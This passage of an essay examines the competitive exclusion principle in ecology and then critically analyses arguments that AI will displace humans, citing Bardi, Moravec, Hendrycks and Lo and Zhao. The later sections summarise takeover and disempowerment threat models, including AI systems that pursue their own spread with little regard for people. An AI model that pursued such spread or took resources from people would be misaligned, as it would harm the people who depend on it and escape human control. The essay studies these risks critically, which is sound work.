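Weber's exception covers both ponds, since in both a predator keeps the competitors too scarce to compete for food. The exception stops his law from correctly predicting that one species excludes the other in the first pond, though it does not make the law false. Eliot could use the first pond as an example of a leaky patch, because the predator that was supposed to explain coexistence does not produce it there.

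Anyone defending a strict law has to specify its conditions. If the law applies only when two species are short of the same food, it covers neither pond. If it applies whenever two species share the same limiting factors, whether food or something else, it covers the first pond, because the predators limit both species in the same way and the water fleas themselves change the number of predators. It does not cover the second pond, because each species there suffers more from its own abundance than from the other's. The broader version of the law is better because it correctly predicts what happens in the first pond.

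An ecologist can fairly set a pond aside in this way if she wrote down beforehand how she would decide whether it tests the principle. Suppose she chose the version about food and said she would check each pond by adding algae. If the water fleas then grow no faster, food was not limiting them, and she must conclude that the pond cannot test her law. She must conclude this even if one species has disappeared, which would otherwise have looked like a success for the law. A supporter who mentions predators only when both species survive is making excuses, because he applies the exception only to results that count against the principle.

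The conditions must be specific as well as stated in advance, since anyone can write "provided nothing interferes" beforehand. An ecologist who discovers late that predators matter can still add them to the law, but she must admit that the earlier version was false and test the new one in other ponds.

The ecologist can then remove the predators from the second pond. The water fleas should multiply until algae run short, and one species should then disappear. Suppose instead that both species persist, each recovers when rare, and every check shows that algae alone limit both. Weber could say that the list of exceptions was incomplete, unless his abstract scheme rules out any further mechanism. Eliot could add the pond to the exceptions he already recognizes, although the particular model that predicted exclusion would have failed. Raerinne and Baedke would count the pond as a genuine exception,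 and their law as false, if the pond met every condition of the law.

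## The principle as an idealization and a guide to research

Even if no two real species are complete competitors, the principle might still be useful. Scientists often work with idealizations, deliberately simplified descriptions that are useful partly for showing how real things differ from them. No body is free of forces, for example, but physicists use Newton's first law to tell when a force is acting. According to this defence, ecologists can use the principle in the same way, to notice when something is allowing two similar species to coexist.

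### The comparison with Newton

According to Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. Hardin imagined an observer in space who tests this by measuring the motion of everything around him. The observer would count motion in a straight line as confirming the law, but he never sees any because gravity acts everywhere. He counts curved paths as confirming it too, reasoning that a force must be bending them. Hardin thought this was just as circular as looking for a hidden difference whenever two species coexist, and concluded that Newton's law and the exclusion principle make sense only as parts of a larger model.

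Physicists can avoid this circularity because other laws give the size of the forces. The law of gravitation gives the pull between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, so a physicist can check whether the pull of the known bodies accounts for a planet's orbit. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained the irregularity in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

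Ecologists have no comparable law for the factors that permit coexistence. They cannot look up a few quantities and calculate from them how a predator or a vitamin will affect two competitors. An ecologist who sees both species survive and infers that "something" must be protecting the weaker one does not know how strong this factor is or where to look for it.

She can do better if she has measured the competitors. In the R* example, species 1 reduces the resource to 0.2, so species 2, which needs 0.3, should shrink by a tenth each day. If 1,000 individuals of species 2 hold steady instead, something must be making up for a loss of 100 a day. Suppose she suspects immigration, but her traps show that only five individuals arrive each day. Immigration then makes up for a twentieth of the loss, and she has to look for what makes up for the rest. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way, but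 he could apply one law of gravitation to every planet, whereas she had to measure both species first.

The comparison with Newton has another weakness. A body moves in a straight line when nothing acts on it, whereas competition causes exclusion by acting on a species. The principle is more like the rule that unsupported books fall. If we see a book a metre above the floor, we are right to look for a shelf, because gravity acts on every book. Competition does not act on every pair of similar species, so an ecologist needs evidence that two species compete before she has reason to look for whatever keeps the weaker one from being excluded.

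### Exponential growth as the default

According to Pâslaru, the philosopher Mark Colyvan and the ecologist Lev Ginzburg instead use Malthus's law as the counterpart to Newton's first law. Under Malthus's law, an undisturbed population keeps multiplying by the same factor. Colyvan and Ginzburg call anything that changes this growth rate an "ecological force", by analogy with a physical force, which changes a body's velocity.

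Pâslaru adapts an example from a textbook. In 1937 people released eight pheasants on Protection Island, off the coast of Washington State, where there was plenty of food and no predators. A year later there were 30, which is 3.75 times as many. If the population kept multiplying by this factor, the number in 1940 would be

8 × 3.75³ ≈ 422

and the actual number was 418. Suppose it had been only 200. The growth rate would then have averaged ln(200/8)/3 ≈ 1.07 a year instead of ln 3.75 ≈ 1.32, and an ecologist could have looked for a predator or a food shortage large enough to explain the difference of 0.25.

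Exponential growth is a better counterpart to Newton's first law than exclusion is, because it is what happens when nothing limits a population. If exponential growth is the default, exclusion cannot be, because two species that both keep growing exponentially do not exclude each other, as in the savings bank example without its ceiling. Exclusion begins only when something limits them, so in Colyvan and Ginzburg's scheme it is a result of ecological forces.

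The growth law also does not identify those forces. Ginzburg and Dale Taneyhill proposed in 1994 that forest moth populations cycle because well-fed mothers have daughters that breed well even after food becomes scarce, so the population overshoots. Their model matched the cycles of six species better than a rival model did, but they wrote that "only empirical work can tell us what the true mechanisms are".

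Palmer compared the exclusion principle to the Hardy–Weinberg principle in genetics. According to Hardy–Weinberg, the proportions of a gene's variants stay the same from one generation to the next if the population is infinite, mating is random, and there is no selection, mutation or migration. No real population meets these conditions, so geneticists can treat each cause of evolution as a breach of one of them. Palmer likewise treated explanations of diversity as breaches of the conditions for exclusion. He stressed that competition could be central to the theory without being central to nature, since he thought that something weakens or interrupts it in most communities.

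The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Palmer says that larger violations of the Hardy–Weinberg conditions mean more evolution. The number of species, however, does not always increase with larger violations of the conditions for exclusion. For instance, a storm that uproots half the trees in a forest creates a variety of habitats, but one that uproots nearly all of them does not. An ecologist therefore needs a separate theory of how storms affect forests to predict the number of species.

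### What the default adds to an explanation

Weber, who defends the principle as a law, also describes its use as a default expectation. In Pâslaru's account of this use, an explanation of coexistence has three parts. An ecologist first describes several species that need the same scarce resources. She then states that, according to the principle, only the best competitor should remain. Finally, she gives a mechanism that prevented this, such as changes in the weather that favour different algae in turn. The principle can therefore help explain coexistence in a lake to which, in Weber's words, it does "not actually apply".

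Philosophers call this contrastive explanation because it explains why one thing happened rather than another. Sunlight and phosphate might explain why the lake contains two algae rather than none, but explaining why it contains two rather than one requires pointing to changing conditions or a difference between the algae.

Pâslaru largely accepts Weber's account of the default but argues that most of the explanation comes from the mechanism. The same principle covers Gause's *Paramecium* and Tilman's diatoms, but the first case depends on resistance to bacterial waste and the second on the need for phosphate and silicate. Ecologists often do not mention the principle. When they explain how Amur honeysuckle, a shrub from north-eastern China, displaces native plants in the United States, they describe how it comes into leaf early and keeps its leaves late, shades its neighbours, takes their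 water and nutrients, and releases chemicals that harm them.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that naming the principle explains why a species disappeared. But a list of mechanisms does not show which of them matter. Two algae may differ in their shells, their colour and their need for phosphate. The maxim that complete competitors cannot coexist prompts an ecologist to ask which difference could keep both in the lake and how large it would have to be, but she needs a theory of competition, such as Tilman's model, to find the answer.

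Pâslaru also points out that researchers who study invasive species often start from the opposite default. They ask why the honeysuckle displaces its neighbours in America when it coexists with other plants at home. This seems reasonable, because they already know the shrub can live among other plants. Ecologists don't all need to share one default, because which outcome needs explaining depends on what the researcher had good reason to expect.

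### Lack's finches

If the principle's main use is to prompt questions, we can judge it by whether those questions were productive. The best-known example is Lack's change of mind about the beaks of the Galápagos finches, which he had at first thought unimportant for feeding. Schoener (1982), in *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition*, quotes Lack's autobiography, in which Lack recalled reading Gause's statement of the principle in 1939 and dismissing it at once. He later worked the idea out for himself over about six months in 1943.

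The principle led Lack to reinterpret facts he already knew, as he had not returned to the islands. A reinterpretation is useful only if it can be tested, and this one could be. If beaks are adaptations to food, birds with the wrong beaks should die when food is scarce. Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in 1981 that in a lean year the large-beaked birds of one finch species survived because they could crack the large seeds that remained. This is good evidence that beak size affects feeding, which Lack had once denied, but it does not show that competition with another species made the beaks diverge.

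Critics at Florida State University asked whether the finches on each island differed from one another more than they would by chance. In 1979 Donald Strong and two colleagues pooled the sizes of all the finches in the archipelago, filled imaginary islands with species drawn at random, and compared these with the real islands. They could not distinguish most of the real patterns from random ones. Defenders of competition replied with other random models and found more nonrandom patterns, and one of the critics, Daniel Simberloff, later agreed that the finches sometimes differ more than they would by chance.

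Robert Colwell and David Winkler found that the method underestimates the effects of competition if competition has already eliminated the species that were too similar to others. Those species are then missing from the pool, so even the random islands contain only finches that survived competition. Their objection is legitimate because they demonstrated the bias in a simulation. If they had merely supposed that the missing species once existed, they would have found another way to protect the principle from contrary evidence.

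### MacArthur's warblers

Robert MacArthur started his 1958 study of warblers from the principle. Five species of these small, insect-eating birds nest together in the spruce forests of New England, and they seemed so alike that they might have been an exception. MacArthur wanted to know what prevented all but one from dying out. He divided the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and recorded how long each species fed in each zone, how the birds moved through the branches, and when they nested. He found that the species fed mainly in different parts of the tree and in different ways. Hardin cited the study two years later as an encouraging start towards a full theory.

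MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed in 1967 that ecologists could calculate competition coefficients from records like these. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of time that two species spend in each zone, their formula is

α = Σp₁p₂ / Σp₁²

where Σ means adding up over all the zones. Suppose one warbler spends 70 percent of its time at the top of the tree, 20 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the bottom, and another does the reverse. (These figures are invented.) Then

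α = (0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07)/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.33

and β is the same. By the Lotka–Volterra equations, the two should coexist unless one has more than three times the carrying capacity of the other.

The calculation assumes that birds feeding in the same place compete, which MacArthur's observations could not establish. If hawks kept the warblers scarce, two species could share every branch without harming each other. If one species chased the other away from the treetops, they would hardly overlap but might compete intensely. Schoener mentions field experiments on rodents that found much overlap without competition in one case and strong competition with little overlap in another. To find out whether the warblers compete, someone would have to remove one species and see whether the others spread into its part of the tree and raise more young.

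MacArthur's search may also have been bound to succeed, because anyone who divides a tree into enough zones and watches five species for long enough will find some difference between them. He discovered a great deal about warblers because he expected a difference, which counts in favour of the principle as a guide to research. But finding differences is weak evidence that they allow the warblers to coexist.

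Other researchers made riskier predictions. MacArthur and Robert May calculated how similar two species could be and still coexist. If the sizes of food each species eats form a bell curve around its preferred size, the two species' preferences should differ by at least about one standard deviation of the curve. In 1975 Tom Fenchel reported that two species of mud snail met this limit wherever they lived together, but were about the same size where they lived apart. The two species had come into contact independently several times in the previous 150 years. Schoener considered this perhaps the theory's most impressive success, but added that later models gave different limits for different circumstances. The snails therefore support the claim that competition can make species diverge more strongly than they support the specific limit of one standard deviation.

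### Walter's case against the default

In 1988 G. H. Walter argued that coexistence needs no special explanation. He re-examined three reputed cases of competitive exclusion in the wild, involving parasitic wasps of the genus *Aphytis*, red and grey squirrels, and flatworms. He thought competition was an unlikely explanation in each case and that researchers had overlooked alternatives. He accepted that species compete, but believed competition is usually too weak and intermittent to have any important ecological effect. He wanted ecologists to study each species' habitat requirements, which he thought became fixed when the species formed.

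Elton was already unsure whether competition had removed the red squirrels. If grey squirrels had brought a disease that killed the reds, for example, the greys would have spread exactly as if they had taken the reds' food. An ecologist who assumes exclusion by default has little reason to look for such a disease.

However, doubts about three cases do not show that exclusion is rare, and Walter's general claim about competition goes beyond those cases. Schoener counted about 140 field experiments on competition between species by the end of 1981, and the great majority found competition in every year they tested for it, though most were too short to detect much change over time. Two studies of lizards found competition only in drought years, but droughts came about every other year. These experiments show that competition is often strong enough to measure, but not how common it is in nature,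 because researchers presumably chose many of the species expecting them to compete. Few field experiments last long enough to show whether competition is strong enough to eliminate a species.

Simha and colleagues also want to change the default assumption, and propose a "coexistence principle" by which ecologists would treat communities of many species as the rule. They grant that the competitive exclusion principle is analytically true and that attempts to explain exceptions to it have taught ecologists a lot. But they object that researchers measure competition and then infer whether species can coexist, instead of studying coexistence directly.

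A survey of recent studies that tested pairs of species for stable coexistence found that, on average, only 41 percent of the pairs in a study passed. The most common result was that none did. If the species live together in nature, perhaps many of them are being excluded, or perhaps tests on isolated pairs miss whatever keeps them together. A third species may change how any two affect each other, and a community of 50 species contains 1,225 pairs.

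The tests could settle which reading is right, though choosing a new default would not. A researcher who concludes that one plant will exclude another should be able to calculate how fast the second will decline. If she predicts that its numbers will halve every five years, and it is just as common in the same plots after 20 years, her test missed something.

### Neutral theory

Stephen Hubbell gave ecologists a default with much more content in his 2001 book *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*. As Bausman describes it in *The Aims and Structures of Ecological Research Programs*, the theory covers species at the same level of the food chain, such as the trees in a forest, and assumes that the total number of individuals stays constant. Every individual has the same chance of dying, reproducing or arriving from elsewhere, whatever its species. Species become common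 or rare by chance, and when one disappears from a forest by chance, an immigrant or newly formed species can replace it.

In neutral theory, the trees compete for space, and a tree competes with other species exactly as it does with its own. The species are complete competitors, but none has any advantage. Hardin used his axiom of inequality to rule this out, but species can differ without the difference having much effect. Bausman writes that species obviously differ, but it is not obvious that their differences are responsible for how common they are.

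Suppose a wood contains 1,000 trees, half of each of two species. Ten trees die each year, and the offspring of a randomly chosen tree fills each gap. In a standard model of this process, the average time until chance eliminates one species is

1,000² × ln 2 ≈ 693,000 deaths, or about 69,000 years

Now suppose instead that one species gains 1 percent on the other in each generation of 100 years. If we ignore chance, the time it needs to go from half the trees to all but one is

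ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations, or about 69,000 years

An ecologist who visits the wood today would find both species in either case, so their presence together does not show whether they have different niches or are equal.

The abundance of each species may not distinguish neutral models from models based on competition either. Neutral models describe the abundances of trees in tropical forests especially well, but Bausman notes that models based on competition can make the same predictions about abundance. The theories differ in some other predictions, and researchers have claimed that data from coral reefs refute neutral theory.

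Bausman reports that the ecologist Graham Bell distinguished two uses of neutral models. In the weak use, an ecologist checks whether a model without species differences fits the data, and if it does, she need not invoke such differences. In the strong use, she claims that chance and immigration actually produced the pattern. A good fit justifies only the weak use. The same caution applies to the competitive exclusion principle, since showing that niche differences could explain coexistence does not show that they do.

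### When a default becomes a habit

An idealization is productive if researchers can find out when it has misled them, and Real and colleagues tried to make the principle productive in this way. They agreed that Hardin's strong form is a tautology, but thought it could be valuable as a model to compare with real data. In their version, they score each place between 0 and 1 for how well it suits each species, and the lower of the two scores is the joint score. They expected two competitors to coexist where the joint score is high, because both get what they need, and one to exclude the other where it is moderate.

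Real and colleagues tested this on native and introduced deer in Great Britain. If they were right, the two species in a pair should occur together in places with middling scores less often than their separate distributions would suggest. This was true in two-thirds of the comparisons. The prediction could have failed, which is an improvement on Hardin's. But they took the successes to show which pairs competitive exclusion affects, and so implied that it does not affect the others. On that reading, the method detects exclusion where it occurs, and no result from any pair of deer would count against the principle.

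Le Verrier's approach was productive even when he was wrong about Mercury, because he said roughly where the missing planet should be, so other astronomers could look for it. The principle becomes an unfalsifiable habit of thought when an ecologist assumes a difference between coexisting species without saying what it is or how large it must be, and never considers that the species might persist together without it.

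In the wood with 1,000 trees, she could compare the two defaults. If niche differences keep both species there, seedlings of whichever species is rare should do better than those of the common one. If the trees are equals, rarity should make no difference. To offset a disadvantage of 1 percent, a species would need an advantage of at least 1 percent when rare. If about half of all seedlings survive, a 1 percent advantage would raise survival from 50 percent to 50.5 percent, and she would need to follow about 157,000 seedlings of each species to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. Without data on that scale, she should admit that she does not know why both species are still there.

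## The argument that AI must displace humans, premise by premise

Writers who apply the competitive exclusion principle to people and artificial intelligence predict an exclusion that has not happened. They therefore have no data like the tree counts ecologists can use to find out whether two species in a wood compete. Their prediction depends on the principle itself, so it matters whether the principle can support predictions.

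### Who makes the argument

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi takes from Gause's flask experiments the law that two species "cannot coexist indefinitely on the same limiting resource". He argues that AI and people will compete for sunlit land, because AI needs electricity from solar panels and people need crops. He considers AI more efficient, so he reasons that it should win and that humans risk being displaced. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole Earth and nothing biological would survive. Bardi does not think this has to happen. He warns that the law depends on what we mean by the "same ecological niche", and he expects AI to move mostly into space.

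The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument earlier. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes his claim that "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec's example was the land bridge at Panama. He wrote that North American mammals crossed it into South America and eliminated almost all the marsupials there in a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in "a completely free marketplace", where robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and drive prices "beyond human reach". Moravec did not mention a shared niche, and his "almost never" allows for exceptions such as opossums, which are marsupials and still live in much of South America.

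*Competitive Exclusion (Gause's Principle)*, an unsigned web page from the You On AI Field Guide, applies the principle to kinds of mental work. It predicts that where people and AI do exactly the same work, that work "will eventually be dominated by whichever form performs better".

Other writers reach similar conclusions without relying on the principle. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes people and AI as "two distinct species" competing for finite resources, but only on the assumption that AI agents are driven to survive.

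The argument from exclusion needs four steps:

1. AI and people depend on the same limiting factors.
2. AI is the better competitor.
3. Complete competitors cannot coexist.
4. So people will die out.

The third step is the principle itself, which is a theorem only under assumptions that real populations often break. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) notes that biologists frequently observe coexistence, and models two consumers that can use the same resource at different ages. A proponent of the argument therefore has to show that people and AI meet the conditions under which exclusion follows.

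### The same limiting factors

Bardi describes the shared niche in two ways. He writes that AI has entered our niche of "symbol-manipulating creatures", and later that AI and people will compete for land. The first is a niche in Elton's sense, a role in the community, and sharing a role does no harm in itself. A machine that proves a theorem does not use up anyone's ability to think. The number of customers who will pay for a proof may be limited, or the supply of electricity, but then the argument has to be about those resources.

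Land is a better candidate, since land covered with solar panels produces little food. But a resource that both use does not necessarily limit both. A company with more electricity can run more computers, but more food no longer speeds population growth in rich countries, where birth rates have fallen despite plentiful food. The R* theorem would apply to people only if food became scarce enough to raise death rates or lower birth rates. The proponent therefore needs a forecast that AI will take enough land to cause such a shortage, which the principle does not provide.

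Bardi comes close to reasoning in a circle when he discusses our extinct relatives. At least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, and he says the other four disappeared because their niche overlapped so much with ours. Chimpanzees and bonobos, he writes, were different enough to survive. He gives a separate reason for the apes' difference, which is that people have no interest in living in trees in a hot, humid forest. But his only evidence that the Neanderthals' niche overlapped with ours is that they are gone. Archaeologists could look for other evidence, for instance by comparing the animal bones that Neanderthals and modern humans left at their campsites.

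### The better competitor

Hendrycks gives several reasons to think AI will surpass people. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might do 11 days' thinking in one second. AI systems could also read everything written on a subject within hours, cooperate in much larger groups than people can, and copy themselves perfectly. He concludes that AIs will be "more capable and fit than humans" in every dimension. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, calls it an unfortunate truth that "AIs will simply be more fit than humans".

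Capability differs from fitness, which Hendrycks defines for an AI system as the degree to which it propagates. If AI is "better" only in the sense that it spreads while people decline, the second premise assumes the conclusion. Hendrycks avoids this by listing abilities that anyone can check beforehand, but someone who uses his list in the argument from exclusion still has to show that these abilities would help AI displace people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that bacteria cannot play chess, yet they persisted after animals evolved. Thinking quickly would make AI the better competitor only if it helped AI manage with less land and energy, or take them from us.

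Hendrycks also captions a diagram "Automation is an indicator of natural selection favoring AIs over humans". Suppose an insurance company replaces 100 clerks with software. This shows that the company prefers AI for the work, but the clerks are still alive and may have as many children as before. Automation would be evidence of selection between AI and people only if it left fewer people in later generations.

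You On AI Field Guide leaves "better" and "same niche" undefined until the result is known. It calls its prediction "already confirmed for code generation", where it says the overlap is nearly complete, but it mentions no measurement of the overlap made before AI began writing code. It also says that designing whole software systems is a different niche, in which people can survive. Either outcome for programmers would therefore fit the prediction, because complete overlap would explain job losses and a different niche would explain continued employment.

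### Whether AI systems form a population

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on AI systems even though people build them, pay for their electricity and decide which ones to copy. He says it needs only three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three. Chrome spread so successfully that its rivals imitated it, and Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022.

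These conditions are enough for selection among AI systems, but not for the exclusion of people. Chrome displaced other browsers without reducing the number of people. The theorem requires two populations that use up a shared resource and whose growth per head depends on how much is left.

It is not obvious what to count as a member of the AI population. Bardi counts architectures, training methods and model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does). But a copy of the weights on an unused disk needs hardly any electricity. The computers that run the model do need it, so they, rather than the weights, compete with us for energy and land. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a more suitable unit, a fixed amount of computing power, so a large model counts as several individuals.

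The units also have to multiply in the right way. In the R* example, each population grew in proportion to its own numbers. Suppose instead that people buy AI machines. If each of H people pays for a tenth of a machine every year, and machines wear out at a rate of 0.2 a year, the number of machines A changes at the rate

dA/dt = 0.1H − 0.2A

and settles at half a machine per person. If the people disappeared, the number of machines would halve about every three and a half years. The proof of exclusion does not work for these machines, because their growth per head depends on how many people there are to buy them.

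AI would come much closer to fitting the theorem if machines mined the materials, made the chips and built the power stations for more machines. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected robots to reach this point, but admitted that our culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings". In a later prediction recorded by Elon University, he said that if a company that owned a robot factory in space went out of business and left it unsupervised, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

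AI that depends on people could still displace some of them. Sheep depend on farmers, but in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants because they expected to earn more from sheep. Companies could likewise take land and energy from other people for AI while the companies' owners prospered. A company that reinvests its profits in more machines also grows roughly in proportion to its size, so companies are closer to a population in the theorem's sense than the machines they buy are. But then some people would be displacing others, which is a different claim from AI displacing humanity.

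Lo and Zhao studied what happens if AI depends completely on people. In their model, a single failure, such as a fault in shared software, can hit every copy of an AI system at once, and people have to restore the copies. A smaller human population can restore fewer of them, so each failure leaves less AI to do harm and people have a chance to recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population cannot converge to zero. But it can still fall very low for a time. Real people, like the pennies in Hardin's bank, cannot be subdivided, so a population that falls low enough is extinct.

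### Losing an activity is not extinction

Bardi illustrates Gause's law with video recorders. VHS drove its rival Betamax off the market, but Sony, which had developed Betamax, stayed in business and began selling VHS recorders in 1988. A programmer who can no longer sell her code resembles Sony, not Betamax. Losing that income may be serious, but she will go hungry only if she also has no other work, savings, land, or help from her family or the state.

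*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents that compete with one another. Only the best-performing agent learns in each round, so agents with the same strategy hinder each other and end up specializing in different conditions. The paper calls this competitive exclusion, although an agent that loses in one set of conditions can switch to another. The diatom *Cyclotella* had no such alternative in Tilman's flask, and someone who argues that people will die out has to show that people would have none either.

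### "Humans will find their own niche"

The usual optimistic reply is that people will find a niche in which AI does not compete with them. In an online discussion of an article by Moravec, Robin Hanson (2000, *Re: Moravec article available*) quoted Hal Finney's remark that some species have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years, so there might be a niche for organisms "who refuse to change". Hanson answered that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around, so the chance of finding "such a cozy niche" might be small. Spudboy100 (2000) suggested that Hanson's answer was true only on one planet, since space might offer niches that last for aeons.

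Hanson was right to consider all species, not just the survivors, but his comparison doesn't measure how often competition eliminates a species. Many ancient species died out for other reasons, such as changes in climate, and some evolved into new ones.

The reply is circular if we identify the niche only after people have survived in it. You On AI Field Guide does name some niches in advance, including strategic advice and deciding what is worth building, but it says only that human abilities there are unmatched "for the moment". If AI masters them too, the guide can always suggest another. Scientific American expresses the hope that machines will leave the Earth to us because they do not need oxygen or organic food. That difference might just as easily make them more dangerous, because machines that do not breathe would have less reason than we do to keep the air breathable.

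Bardi predicts more specifically that people would keep the places where solar panels work badly, such as cloudy forests, monsoon valleys and high latitudes. He compares the boundary between AI and people to the treeline on a mountain, above which grass gets the sunlight because trees cannot grow there. The prediction could fail, since companies might build large solar farms for AI in those places too.

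Trees cannot live above the treeline, but panels still produce some electricity under cloud, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a panel has to earn $10 a year to pay for itself, and earns $30 in a desert and $15 in a cloudy valley. Companies will cover the desert first, but will then have reason to cover the valley too. The valley is safe only if panels there earn less than $10, or if AI stops expanding before it gets there. Bardi accepts that people could panel over these regions, and relies on AI finding better energy in space. But energy in space would keep panels out of the valley only if it lowered the price of their electricity, or if investors had too little money for both.

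### A version that names the resource in advance

A proponent can avoid the circularity by saying beforehand which resource AI and people share, and at what point people would lose it. Moravec's market argument comes close to this. If land is the resource, the better competitor is whoever can pay more for it and still survive.

Suppose it takes a fifth of a hectare to grow one person's food, and a person can spend $4,000 a year on renting that land. (The figures in this example are invented.) People can then pay at most

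$4,000/0.2 = $20,000 per hectare

If an AI company can earn $25,000 from each hectare of solar panels after its other costs, it can outbid farmers for the land. If that holds for all the land that can grow food, and people have no other source of food, they will starve. Anyone could estimate the two bids without waiting to see who survives, and each step of the argument could be wrong. The AI company and the farmers don't have to be alike in any way except that they bid for the same land.

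The example also shows how people could avoid losing the land. If the government taxed the AI companies and gave each person another $1,500 a year, people could pay $27,500 per hectare and outbid the company. Moravec made this exception himself, writing that we do not live in a completely free market and that a government could use taxes to support people on what robots produce, "perhaps for a long while".

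AI could also eliminate people by making conditions unfit for them, for example by polluting the water their crops need. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likens this pollution to theft, because the polluter destroys something of value without paying for it. A proponent of this argument could specify the level of pollution at which crops fail and estimate how much pollution AI industry would add. The argument would not need the exclusion principle, since AI can poison water it has no use for.

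### What "must" would require

These versions show how AI could displace people. To show that it must, a proponent would have to establish that:

- AI will go on expanding until land or energy is too scarce for people to live on what is left;
- it can do this without people, or some people will go on helping it;
- it will win everywhere that people can live, so that they have no refuge; and
- nobody will change the taxes, the ownership of land or the AI systems themselves in time to prevent it.

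The fourth premise is especially hard to establish because people, unlike *Paramecium*, can see a shortage coming and pass laws. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests treating competition between people and AI as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side suffers losses for as long as it stays in. Such contests may end in agreements to share the resource. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models the relationship as mutual dependence, with an outcome that depends partly on government. It predicts that too little government would permit domination or collapse. Neither paper shows that AI would keep an agreement or that governments would act in time, but the competitive exclusion principle doesn't show that they wouldn't.

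Lo and Zhao's results depend on conditions too. They divide AI activity into work that helps people and work that serves only AI's own growth, which they assume harms people. After a shared failure, people prefer to restore the AI that has helped them, so natural selection can favour some helpful work as a kind of insurance. If people always recognize helpful AI and offer no other reward, the share of helpful work that selection favours is

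f = p/c − (1 − p)h

(or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one). Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, c is the fraction of its resources that AI gives up by helping, and h is AI's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the share is 0.41 if h is 0.1 and 0.23 if h is 0.3. If people need at least a third of AI's work to be helpful, and AI can outgrow them without their help in both cases, then people and AI coexist when h is 0.1, but people die out when h is 0.3.

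In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people could restore more AI as their own numbers grew, which made helping them more worthwhile. The outcome then depended on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 of these simulations from the same starting point, varying only when the failures happened. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model also does not support the argument from exclusion, because its people and AI share no limiting resource. When they coexist, both grow without limit, and when people die out, the cause is the harm that Lo and Zhao assumed.

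### Risk arguments that do not need the principle

Someone who rejects the argument from exclusion may still have good reasons to think that AI is dangerous. Hendrycks's main argument is that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI, and restrict it less, will tend to beat their competitors. The most influential AI systems may therefore be ones that pursue their own spread and care little about people. This argument does not depend on AI and people sharing a niche, though he may be wrong about how strong the competitive pressure is.

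The same is true of an argument about states in Scientific American. In its example, AI runs two countries whose people no longer contribute to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on them and more on technology. The second becomes more powerful, may conquer the first, and may eventually decide to do without its own people. The competitors in this example are the two countries, and the people are an expense.

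David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expects people to lose influence gradually, as businesses and other institutions find AI better than the human alternative. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports that he does not consider this inevitable and proposes ways to resist it, such as regulation and tracking AI's influence. People could lose much of their say in how society works and still have enough to eat, so evidence that they are not about to starve would not address his concern.

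Other arguments depend only on power. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, an extremely strong superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, "can take at will from humans". It could do this without being a complete competitor.

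## Work, electricity and land as tests of competition between AI and people

An ecologist can test whether two algae compete by measuring what each one needs and then observing what happens when they share a flask. Economists can similarly estimate which jobs AI can do and then see whether people lose those jobs. The You On AI Field Guide called its prediction confirmed for programming without first making such an estimate.

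### Measuring the overlap first

Indices of occupational exposure to AI usually start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. For the best-known index, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked people and the language model GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, a half if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score a half and two score 0. The occupation's exposure is

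(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.6

Eloundou and colleagues released their scores in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. They based the scores on descriptions of tasks rather than on employment, so jobs with high scores could later have grown or shrunk.

The Anthropic Economic Index is less independent of the outcome, because it counts what people ask the AI model Claude to do and was first released in 2025. If a company had already replaced its translators with Claude, the company's requests would raise the score for translators. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoided this problem for college subjects by using the jobs that graduates of each subject held before AI tools spread.

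However, a high score does not show that AI and people compete. Suppose AI halves both the time it takes to design a website and the price. Designers then have 50 percent more work if customers order three times as many websites, but 25 percent less if they order only one and a half times as many.

### The gap among young workers

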